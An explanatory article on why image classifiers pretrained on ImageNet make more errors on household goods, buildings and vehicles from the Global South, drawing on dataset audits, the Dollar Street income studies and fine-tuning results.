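# Why image models pretrained on ImageNet misidentify goods, buildings and vehicles in the Global South

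## How a pretrained model can fail on another region's pictures

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a photograph. Developers rarely build one from scratch. They usually adapt a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large general image collection. For over a decade that collection has usually been ImageNet, a set of labelled web photographs mostly from North America and Europe. Models trained on it tend to make more mistakes on soap, stoves, houses and minibuses photographed in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

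In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) mention aids for visually impaired people, photo albums and image search as uses of such models. Cities use related models to count traffic from street cameras, and mapmakers use the buildings that a model finds in satellite pictures to estimate where people live.

### From pixels to a class name

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A classifier passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Near the end, the classifier produces a list of numbers, called features, that describe the picture before the classifier names it. *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k*, on the model-sharing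 platform Hugging Face, describes a small network that turns a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid with 576 numbers in each cell, then condenses that grid into a single list.

The final layer does the naming. It holds one set of weights for each class, multiplies every feature by the matching weight and adds up the products:

score of a class = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + a constant

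A formula called the softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. During training, the software compares these percentages with the correct label and slightly adjusts the weights in every layer so that the correct class would have scored higher. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

Developers fix the list of classes, called the label set, before training starts. ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training pictures for these classes, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The classifier's percentages must add up to 100 across the 1,000 classes, so it cannot return "none of these". It gives a picture of something outside the list one of the listed names anyway, sometimes with a high percentage.

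### Why developers start from ImageNet weights

Even the small model on the Hugging Face page has 2.55 million weights, and a few hundred pictures are far too few to set them well from a random start. This makes it appealing to start from pretrained weights. In *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, a guide for users of the software library PyTorch, Chilamkurthy (2017) trains a model to tell ants from bees with about 120 training pictures of each. He starts from ImageNet weights and tries two methods. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the pretrained model on the new pictures, reaches 92.8% accuracy at best. Last-layer retraining, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new final layer, reaches 94.8%. The difference is about three pictures out of roughly 150, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. The ant and bee pictures also come from ImageNet,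 an advantage that a developer with photographs of Ugandan market stalls would not have.

Starting from pretrained weights still usually helps on harder tests. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tried 16 network designs on 12 datasets, and fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from random weights in 189 of the 192 combinations. The gain can be tiny, as on a set of 196 car models, where their best network scored 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) reports larger gains from pretrained weights, of about 5 to 18 points, on four kinds of retinal-image task.

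A retina looks nothing like the average web photograph, so features can evidently be useful on pictures very different from those they were learned from. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) extends this to X-rays of metal castings, on which ImageNet weights beat DINOv3, a newer kind of pretraining on unlabelled web images. DINOv3 did better on colour pictures, but only after fine-tuning of the whole network.

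How much of the network to retrain depends on how many pictures are available. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Deep Learning Optimization and Computer Vision* recommend retraining only the last layer with very little data and fine-tuning with a moderate amount. With a very large dataset, training from scratch is also reasonable. Few developers in poorer countries have that many pictures. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) points out that resources for making new datasets may be limited there, which makes free ones such as ImageNet especially attractive.

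The result depends on which part of the model the developer reuses. The developer can run the finished classifier unchanged, with its 1,000 class names. When Shankar and colleagues ran an ImageNet classifier on pictures of bridegrooms that helpers in Hyderabad had found online, it often returned "chain mail". The developer can instead keep the features, replace the final layer, and train the new layer or the whole network on local pictures with local class names. The Hugging Face page gives code for both running the classifier and extracting its features, and it showed 22.9 million downloads in one month.

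If a classifier labels an Indian bridegroom as chain mail, its features may still be good enough for a new final layer, trained on some labelled examples, to tell bridegrooms from wedding guests quite well. So ImageNet pretraining can help even in places where classifiers with the original ImageNet final layer do badly.

### What differs between two regions' pictures

Distribution shift is any difference between the pictures a model was trained on and the pictures it is used on. Researchers call the unfamiliar pictures out-of-distribution. Distribution shift covers at least four problems, and adding more training pictures solves only some of them.

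DeVries and colleagues ran six recognition systems on a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal, and all six gave "food" as their top label. "Soap" was the right label, but the object did not look like the soap the systems had learned from. Surroundings can also mislead a model, for example when a toothbrush is in a home without a bathroom. In other cases, the same varieties of an object exist everywhere but in different proportions, which *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) calls subpopulation shift.

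Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, a collection of pictures from the United States and Asia, write the probability of meeting a given picture with a given class as a product:

P(picture, class) = P × P(object | class) × P(class)

The vertical bar means "given". They call changes in the three factors context shift, design shift and prior shift. The formula assumes that, within a class, the object and its background vary independently. This is a simplification, since a clay stove is rarely found in a fitted kitchen, but it isolates the last factor, how often each class occurs.

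Those rates differ a lot between regions. Railway stations and outdoor markets are common in the Asian pictures, and baseball stadiums are common in the American ones. When Kalluri and colleagues listed the 200 ImageNet classes with the most pictures in each region, only 62 classes appeared on both lists. A classifier learns these rates during training. If a blurred photograph fits a station and a stadium equally well, a model trained on nine times as many stadiums as stations should give the stadium a 90% probability. That is a sensible guess in Ohio but a poor one in Uttar Pradesh. Rates explain only part of the lost accuracy. An American-trained model lost 20.1 points of accuracy on Asian scenes, and it still lost 12.9 after the researchers balanced the classes. For objects, the loss shrank from 19.4 points to 15.4.

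ImageNet's 1,000-class list leaves out some things that are common in other regions, such as the auto-rickshaws that fill Indian streets. The nearest class is the jinrikisha, a two-wheeled cart that a person pulls. Adding photographs of Indian traffic cannot fix this unless someone also adds a class. DeVries and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to language, because dataset builders usually start from English words, and some clothes, festivals and household items have no English name. ImageNet also includes classes that are rare in some regions. Shankar and colleagues' helpers in Hyderabad, for example, struggled to find anyone from their own community to illustrate a baseball "infielder".

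Finally, one word can cover different objects. In the photographs that DeVries and colleagues used, "refrigerator" in a poor household may mean pots and pans for keeping things cool. The label describes what the object is for, but a classifier works only from its appearance. If the classifier returns "pot", strict scoring counts an error, though many people would accept the answer. Fine-tuning on these pictures might train it to label pots as refrigerators, which is not clearly an improvement.

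### Classifying with written names

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text instead of from a fixed set of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Each training batch contained 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion possible picture–text matches, of which only 32,768 were correct. Training adjusted both networks so that the two lists were similar for the correct matches and dissimilar for the rest.

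Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples for the task. The user writes down some class names and puts each into a phrase; *CHiLS* (2023) gives "A photo of a {}" as the standard template. The model returns the name whose phrase is closest to the picture. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures.

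Adding "auto-rickshaw" to such a list is easy, but whether the model then recognises one depends on what its training captions covered. Radford and colleagues gathered those captions with search terms built mainly from common words in English Wikipedia. Similarly, adding "soap" to the list does not make the model better at recognising Nepalese soap.

### Scoring the answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Russakovsky and colleagues chose top-5 because ImageNet names only one object per picture. If a picture labeled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a model that ranks "apple" first has hardly made a mistake. Top-1 better reflects what a blind user gets from a phone that reads a single name aloud.

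A model's regional gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between its best and worst regions. Kalluri and colleagues measured this gap for objects by training two networks of the same design, one on American pictures and the other on Asian ones.

| Training pictures | Top-1 / top-5 on US pictures | Top-1 / top-5 on Asian pictures | Regional gap, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
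| United States | 56.4% / 78.0% | 37.0% / 63.4% | 19.4 / 14.5 points |
| Asia | 40.4% / 64.6% | 60.4% / 80.2% | 19.9 / 15.6 points |

In the lower row, the model trained on Asian pictures did well on them and badly on American ones, so the American-trained model's gap can't be explained simply by Asian pictures being harder. Top-5 scoring narrows the gap here, but on scenes it widened the American-trained model's gap from 20.1 points to 21.9.

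A model that finds vehicles or buildings has to locate them as well as name them. The usual measure of location is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and many tests count an object as found at 0.5 or above. Russakovsky and colleagues show how harsh this is on small objects. If the predicted box extends five pixels too far on every side of a 10 by 10 pixel object, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. With the same error on a 100 by 100 pixel object, it is 0.83. Small outlining errors can therefore produce low scores on small houses, but would hardly affect the score on a warehouse.

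The standard score for finding and naming objects together is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence required to report an object usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes, from 0 to 1.

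Any of these scores can hide a regional gap if the tester reports only one number for all regions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of region A's pictures and 60% of region B's. If 95% of the test pictures come from A, the model scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5%, which looks good. If only 20% come from A, the same model scores 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 60 = 66%, although the regional gap is still 30 points.

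The average can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. If a new version scores 91% in A and 45% in B, the average on the test set drawn mostly from A rises to 88.7%, and a developer who looks only at that number will adopt the new version. On the test set drawn mostly from B, the average falls from 66% to 54.2%.

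## Where the training pictures come from

ImageNet does not record the country of each photograph, so researchers have to infer it from other clues. In 2017, Shankar and colleagues at Google did this for ImageNet and for Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They used text that accompanied the pictures and data attached to their web addresses. They could identify a country for roughly 2 million of the Open Images pictures. They could do so for a smaller share of the 14 million pictures in the ImageNet release they examined, but they did not report the figure.

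Among pictures whose country of origin could be identified, about 32% in Open Images and 45% in ImageNet came from the United States. China supplied 1% in both collections and India about 2%. In Open Images, six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60%. In *Design AI so that it's fair*, Zou and Schiebinger (2018) compare the ImageNet figures with world population: the United States has about 4% of the world's people, while China and India together have about 36%.

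Zou and Schiebinger's chart presents the percentages as shares of all 14 million ImageNet pictures, which is a broader claim than the audit made. For Open Images, the team could not place 7 million of the 9 million pictures, so the 32% American share describes only the rest. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if none of the unplaced pictures were American, to 85%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is plausible. The uncertainty is greater for ImageNet. *Classification for everyone* (2023) puts Flickr pictures, the ones that can carry location data, at only 10–20% of ImageNet, and some of those have none. A two-day search conducted for that paper found 50,249 ImageNet pictures with a location, again mostly from North America and Europe.

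The gaps in the location data are probably not random either. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and four European ones. About 24% of the results for Switzerland had map coordinates, compared with 14% for Sierra Leone and 7% for Rwanda. Switzerland had 18 times as many pictures with coordinates as Sierra Leone, which has a similar population, but 10 times as many search results overall. Audits that rely on coordinates may therefore exaggerate the shortage of African pictures, though a tenfold difference is still large.

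In their 2019 paper testing recognition systems on household goods, DeVries and colleagues used Flickr's location data to draw density maps of ImageNet, Open Images and COCO, another widely used training collection, and compared them with a map of world population. All three collections had far fewer pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia than those places' populations would suggest. The maps give no percentages and leave out every picture without Flickr location data, so they support the general pattern found in the 2017 audit but cannot make its figures more precise.

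### Bridegrooms from Hyderabad

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether the skew affects what classifiers get right. They used two publicly available classifiers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. They asked crowd workers in Hyderabad to search the web for pictures that matched certain labels and showed people from a community the workers identified with. Spot checks of the bridegroom pictures suggested that they showed Indian wedding traditions.

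For each picture, the team recorded the log-likelihood of the correct label, the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave it, so values closer to zero are better. Both classifiers gave the Hyderabad bridegrooms much lower values than the bridegrooms in the standard test sets, so the problem is not limited to ImageNet. The Open Images classifier showed a similar drop for "woman", a class that ImageNet lacks. The paper plots these values as curves and gives no accuracy percentages, so its results cannot be compared with the regional gaps in later studies.

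Besides "chain mail", the ImageNet classifier's wrong answers included "cloth", "academic gown" and "vestment". These are all fabrics or things to wear, which suggests that the unfamiliar wedding clothes misled it. The team checked this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's score. In every picture they looked at, the map highlighted the man's face and not his clothes, which they call surprising but don't explain. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture affect the score, but not what the classifier took them to be, so the maps don't establish why it answered "chain mail".

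Hyderabad is only one city, so the team also gathered web pictures from 15 countries, using the same kind of location clues, and scored them with the Open Images classifier. Pictures of American and Australian bridegrooms mostly scored high. Scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread much more evenly from low to high, so the classifier recognised some easily and others hardly at all. For some other labels, scores were similar across countries, so a shortage of training pictures from a country evidently does not hurt every class equally.

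The team's selection method probably makes the differences look smaller than they are. A picture entered the 15-country comparison only if another Google classifier had labelled it as, say, a bridegroom. If that classifier mislabelled a picture of an Ethiopian bridegroom, the picture was left out. The workers in Hyderabad relied on web search, which also uses image classifiers to some extent. If these tools share the weaknesses of the classifiers under test, they will have excluded many of the hardest pictures.

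Shankar and colleagues tested only labels concerning people, though they expected similar differences in transport, sports and wildlife. They also used trained classifiers with their original label sets, without retraining any on a more balanced collection. The results are consistent with skewed training data causing the errors, but they do not rule out other causes, and they give little evidence of how well the same features would work with a new final layer.

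### Search words and uploaders

ImageNet's builders started from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. Crane the bird and crane the machine are separate concepts, so they became separate ImageNet classes. For each concept, the builders searched Flickr and other image search engines for its synonyms. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, a search engine usually returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the builders added longer queries such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

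The English starting point that DeVries and colleagues criticise therefore applies fully to ImageNet's list of classes, but only partly to its searches.

Crowd workers then checked whether each picture showed the object, using a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they had no alternative labels to choose from. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 99.7% of the labels in their sample checks were correct, but this only measures how many wrong pictures got in. If the searches for "stove" returned no clay stoves, the workers had none to approve, and the collection could still score 100%.

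DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi to see how much the language mattered. The results looked clearly different, but the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, since they print only four or five pictures per search and count nothing. One of the four pictures for "spices" in Hindi came from the University of Michigan's environment school, so searching in a local language does not always turn up pictures by local photographers.

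Open Images makes it possible to separate the effect of search words from the effect of which pictures are available, because its builders collected pictures without a list of class names or tags. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Open Images Dataset V4* how they took all the Flickr pictures that carried a certain free licence in November 2015, then removed duplicates, offensive material and pictures that also appeared elsewhere on the web. The United States still supplied about a third of the pictures whose country Shankar and colleagues could identify, and India about 2%. English search words cannot explain that, so most of the skew in Open Images must come from who uploads to Flickr and who chooses a free licence. ImageNet's American share is higher, at 45% against 32%, but the two samples are too different to attribute the gap to ImageNet's English class list.

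A collection's labels can also omit objects that the labelling software fails to recognise. For the Open Images test set, a classifier proposed labels and people checked those with a confidence above 0.5. A bar of soap that the classifier scored lower would get no "soap" label, so recognising it would not raise a later model's test score.

Even the pictures that come from poorer countries may show little of daily life there. Naggita and colleagues compared the coordinates of Flickr pictures with the home locations in the photographers' profiles. Foreigners had taken about 4.3 times as many of the Sierra Leone pictures as locals, compared with 1.4 times as many in Switzerland. Profiles are an imperfect guide, since a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs her family on a visit home counts as a foreigner.

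The crowd workers who sorted the pictures for Naggita and colleagues found that about 90% of those from each continent were taken in public places. The shortage of African household pictures therefore comes mostly from the low total, not from visitors preferring to photograph landscapes and markets over kitchens. If 10% of Sierra Leone's 7,303 pictures with coordinates show homes, 18 years of uploads have produced only about 730 pictures to cover every kind of household object.

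*REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for auditing image collections, reports a similar result for YFCC100M, a large public set of Flickr pictures. In many countries with few pictures, the captions were often in a foreign language, which again suggests that visitors took them. But when the researchers used visual models to compare pictures taken by tourists and by locals, they found no notable difference. They had to guess who was a tourist from the language and tags, which could have hidden a real difference. Still, the evidence that pictures from poorer countries are scarce is much stronger than the evidence that visitors' pictures look different.

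### Image–text collections in 2026

Vision-language models learn from collections far larger than ImageNet, and few of the pictures in them carry coordinates. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used the captions to locate the pictures instead. They took up to a million captions for each of 20 common words, such as "house", "kitchen", "car" and "road", from three collections of captioned web pictures: the English part of Re-LAION, DataComp1B and CC12M.

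Place names are hard for software to interpret. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. Basu and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, pick out any place name in the caption. A program then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places, and the model used those matches to choose a country. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the object, such as a photograph of a house's owners with a caption about the house.

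They checked the country labels in three ways. On 5,000 web captions that they had labelled by hand, 91% of the model's country labels were correct (its precision), and it found the right country for 93% of the captions that named a place (its recall). On captions into which they had inserted about 57,000 place names from around the world, precision was 97% and recall was 91%. On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Kiribati, precision was 95% and recall was 91%, while simple matching against a list of place names had a precision of only 13%. The model seems to work nearly as well for obscure places as for famous ones, although Wikipedia sentences are tidier than most web captions.

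The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the English captions that named a place. In ImageNet the same three countries made up 56% of the pictures with a known location, going by the figures that Zou and Schiebinger quote. The newer collections may be slightly less concentrated, but a caption and a map coordinate are different kinds of evidence. By continent, the shares in percent were:

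| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 0.2 |

South America's share of the pictures depends heavily on the caption language, so a developer who keeps only pictures with English captions discards many from that continent. Africa's share is small in every column, though the team did not study captions in Arabic, French or Swahili.

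In the English part of Re-LAION, the number of captions per country correlated strongly with the size of the economy (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with income per person (0.22). This helps to explain why India, with a large economy and low average incomes, is among the countries that appear most often. Basu and colleagues also compared captions about houses with the number of households in each country. For nearly half of all countries, their share of these captions was less than two-thirds of their share of households.

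Between 55% and 58% of the English captions, depending on the collection, named no place. Captions of indoor scenes were the least likely to name one. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions and 88% of toilet captions had no location, against 17% for hotels. Geolocation software that works from the picture alone was no substitute, since the best program tested named the right country for only 20% of kitchens. So for the household goods that classifiers often get wrong, the origin of most training pictures is still unknown. Some of the captions that do name a place are also poor evidence of where someone took the picture. One of the paper's examples advertises an American flag in a wooden frame, which someone could have photographed anywhere.

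A country can have many pictures and still appear in only a few kinds of scene. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. It starts from a table of how similar each picture is to every other, according to CLIP's features. The calculation turns this table into a list of weights λ that add up to 1, one for each independent way in which the pictures vary:

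Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

If all the pictures are identical, a single weight equals 1 and the score is 1. With four completely different pictures, each weight is ¼ and the score is 4.

Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation in Re-LAION was a moderate 0.54. Norway had 715 pictures of roads and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and scored 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads through scenery. The Mexican ones included people and cars, and their captions often mentioned police or migrants. Mexico's higher score may therefore come more from news photographs than from a good range of ordinary Mexican roads. The comparison also leaves out the countries with the fewest pictures, because a country needed more than 100 pictures of an object to receive a score. Morocco just qualified for kitchens with 144 pictures, while the United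 States had 30,818.

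## Household goods in 54 countries

Dollar Street is a collection of household photographs. Its photographers went to people's homes and recorded each family's country and income, information that most kitchen pictures on the web lack. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, began collecting the photographs in 2014 to show how people live at different income levels. Researchers later used them to test image classifiers.

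### How Gapminder collected the pictures

*The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the photographs were collected. Gapminder used household surveys to decide what kinds of family to look for. The photographers, some professional and some volunteers, approached families directly, often with the help of a local "fixer". They spent up to a day in each home, photographing items from a list, such as toothbrushes, stoves and favourite shoes. Families received no money, though a photographer could offer a small gift such as a family portrait. The homes are not a random sample, since some families will have refused to let a stranger photograph their belongings.

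The income figure is an estimate of consumption. Families reported what they earned and consumed, including the value of any food they grew themselves. Gapminder divided the total among the adults, with an allowance for children, and converted it to US dollars adjusted for local prices. In a household "under $50 a month", each adult consumes less than $50 worth of goods a month at American prices. Because the amounts are self-reported, small differences between homes mean little.

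The 2022 research release of *Dollar Street* contains 38,479 pictures from 404 homes in 63 countries, tagged with 289 topics. The homes' monthly incomes range from $26.99 to $19,671, and half the pictures come from homes with incomes of $685 or less. MLCommons, the non-profit organisation that hosts the collection, lists two open licences for it, CC-BY and CC-BY-SA 4.0. Both allow commercial use, which ImageNet's terms do not.

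Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 pictures from India and 45 from Canada. The country counts add up to 17,080 for Asia, 7,702 for the Americas, 7,516 for Africa and 6,181 for Europe (the paper's regional table swaps the Asian and American totals). Oceania is almost absent, with 94 pictures from Papua New Guinea that the release files under Asia. Still, about 20% of the pictures come from Africa, compared with under 4% of the English web captions that name a place.

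### The 2019 test

DeVries and colleagues at Facebook used an earlier, smaller version of the collection, with 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes and 20,455 pictures. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services on these pictures: Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson. They also tested an open model, a ResNet-101 trained on the public Tencent ML Images collection. The model's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 78.8%.

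Each service has its own label set, and none matches Dollar Street's list of classes, so the team could not score the answers automatically. Human judges saw the photograph, its Dollar Street label and a system's five highest-ranked answers, and decided whether any of the five matched the label. This is top-5 accuracy with some leniency about wording.

The team sorted the pictures by household income into groups of about 2,372 and averaged the six systems' accuracy in each group. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those above $3,500. All six systems showed this income gap, and for some it was larger than 10 points.

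The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the error rate as about 10% lower for the poorest households, which would mean that the systems work better for them. The results section and its chart clearly show lower accuracy for these households. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 10% is in percentage points. This ambiguity matters much less than the mistake, because if accuracy in the richest homes were 80%, a proportional drop of 10% would be 8 points instead of 10.

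In their introduction, DeVries and colleagues report that accuracy is 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. In the results section, they give the difference as about 15 points. One version of the paper presents this figure as the average of all six systems, but the workshop version presents it as the result for Amazon Rekognition alone.

The Somali figure is probably based on very few pictures. The 2022 release has only 52 from Somalia, and they may all show one household, since the average home in the release supplied about 95. Even if the 52 were independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points. Burkina Faso, with 528 pictures, is a safer comparison.

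The team also tested Facebook's own recognition system, which produced a similar map. VentureBeat's *Major object recognition systems favor people with more money* reports that Facebook planned to respond by training its networks on images with hashtags in languages other than English.

### Soap and spices

The paper illustrates the problem with two pairs of photographs, and prints the leading answers from each system:

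| System | Soap, Nepal ($288 a month) | Soap, UK ($1,890) | Spices, Philippines ($262) | Spices, US ($4,559) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink | bottle, beer, counter, drink, open | bottle, wall, counter, food |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet | container, food, bottle, drink, stock | container, food, can, medicine, stock |
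| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory | product, yellow, drink, bottle, plastic bottle | seasoning, seasoned salt, ingredient, spice, spice rack |
| Amazon | food, confectionary, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet | beverage, beer, alcohol, drink, bottle | shelf, tin, pantry, furniture, aluminium |
| Watson | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser | food, larder food supply, pantry, condiment, food seasoning | tin, food, pantry, paint, can |
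| Open model | food, dish, matter, fast food, nutriment | lotion, toiletry, soap dispenser, dispenser, after shave | condiment, sauce, flavorer, catsup, hot sauce | spice rack, chili sauce, condiment, canned food, rack |

No label in the first column is close to soap. Even for the British soap, only Watson and the open model named a soap dispenser. The other four mostly named the room and its fittings, which a strict judge would also mark wrong.

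The results for spices are less one-sided. Google and the open model recognised the American spices, and Azure and Amazon labelled the Philippine ones as beer. However, Watson's answers included "food seasoning" for the Philippine picture, while it gave "paint" for the American one, so it arguably did better on the poorer household's spices. The paper does not report how the judges scored these four photographs.

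The 20 classes with the largest income gaps in accuracy all have gaps of more than 20 points. The list starts with living rooms, beds, guest beds, bathrooms and kitchens. It also includes stoves, refrigerators, toilets and shampoo, but not soap or spices.

### Judges, labels and incomes

All the judges were in the United States, which DeVries and colleagues attributed to "external constraints". From informal checks, they thought the effect was very small. The judges were given the correct label, so they did not need to recognise Nepalese soap themselves. But they had to decide whether "pot" was an acceptable answer for a picture labelled "refrigerator", and someone who keeps food cool in a pot might be more likely to accept it. A second group of judges in, say, India or Kenya could have scored a sample of the same answers to show how much the judges' location mattered.

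The 2022 release has an even stranger function-based label. If a family brush their teeth with their hands, a picture of a hand may be tagged as both "hand palm" and "toothbrush". Room labels have a similar problem, since a family with one room may sleep in what is labelled a living room. Such labels probably inflate the income gap, because substitutes and shared rooms are more common in poor homes, but the 2019 paper does not count such cases.

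Separating the effect of income from that of geography is harder. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts the pictures in a later version of Dollar Street by region and income level. Africa had 2,141 pictures from low-income homes and 280 from high-income ones. Europe had none from low-income homes and 1,455 from high-income ones. Comparing Africa with Europe therefore largely means comparing poor homes with richer ones.

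DeVries and colleagues tried to separate the effects of income and country by repeating the income analysis on the 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy again rose with income, so differences between countries cannot explain the whole income gap. This check is weaker than it looks because the pictures came from few homes. The 2019 collection averaged about 77 pictures per home, so India's probably came from around 30 homes, and each income group of roughly 200 pictures from two or three. One unusual kitchen could noticeably shift a group's score. The error bars on the paper's income charts show how much the six systems differed, not how much the result would change with different homes.

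The team did not compare homes with similar incomes in different countries. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), Dollar Street's creators believe that homes look different mainly because of income and not necessarily because of country. If they are right, part of what looks like a regional gap is an income gap, and pictures from wealthy households in Lagos or Delhi would do little to close it.

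### Fine-tuning on the 2022 release

The commercial services' training pictures are not public, so the 2019 test can't show how much of the error comes from ImageNet. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers directly. They matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes, which gave them 21,536 usable pictures. They then ran seven types of pretrained model on these, keeping the models' original 1,000 class labels.

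Gaviria Rojas and colleagues then fine-tuned one of these models, a ResNet-50, on 60% of the pictures. They kept all of each family's pictures in the same split, so the model could not score higher by memorising homes that appeared again in the test. Training took about two hours on a low-cost graphics processor. Top-5 accuracy afterwards averaged 75.0%, which they describe as consistent across the four income groups.

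| Monthly income | Top-5 accuracy before fine-tuning (average of seven model types) | Approximate gain, if every group reached 75% |
|---|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% | 57 points |
| $200–684 | 34.1% | 41 points |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% | 30 points |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% | 18 points |

The income gap before fine-tuning was 39 points, about four times the 2019 figure, even though this comparison used quarters of the data rather than just the two extremes. Stricter scoring probably explains much of the difference. In 2019 a person could accept any reasonable wording, but here the answer had to be one particular ImageNet class.

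Some of the matches are very loose. *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022), which gives the complete list, pairs "ceiling" with "tile roof", "salt" with "salt shaker" and "everyday shoes" with "running shoe". "Soap for hands and body" becomes "soap dispenser", so even a model that could label a bar of soap correctly would be marked wrong. "Washing clothes/cleaning" becomes "washing machine", which penalises a model for not identifying a machine in a home where people wash clothes by hand. Mismatches like these should lower accuracy most in the poorest homes.

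They also make the improvement harder to interpret, since a fine-tuned model can gain points by learning to call a bucket of laundry a "washing machine". It can also learn that only about 60 of the 1,000 ImageNet names occur as correct answers. Five random guesses among 60 equally common classes would include the right one about 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% among 1,000. So the 57-point gain in the poorest group overstates how much better the model became at recognizing what was in the pictures.

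The team also fine-tuned the model on one income group at a time and tested it on all four. Accuracy fell steadily as income decreased after training on the richest homes, and as income increased after training on the poorest. Each group generally gained most when the training pictures came from homes with similar incomes. If fine-tuning had only taught the model which 60 names to use, the source of the pictures should have mattered much less.

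This result is not conclusive, because the odd labels also vary with income. "Washing machine" may mean a bucket in one group and a machine in another. But the result suggests that a developer who collects pictures only from middle-class homes in Nairobi should not expect the full benefit in poorer homes.

If the test portion contained a fifth of the families, it had about 80 homes, or 20 per income group. The paper reports neither error bars nor whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only the final layer. Its "before" figures average seven types of model, while the "after" figure comes from one. Without a model trained from random weights on the same pictures, readers can't tell how much the ImageNet pretraining helped. Still, noise alone probably doesn't explain why a 39-point gap between income groups mostly disappeared after two hours of training.

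### Later tests and packaged goods

The commercial services have changed a great deal since February 2019, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the household-goods test on them. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar pictures, and tries it with open models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on these pictures too, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order.

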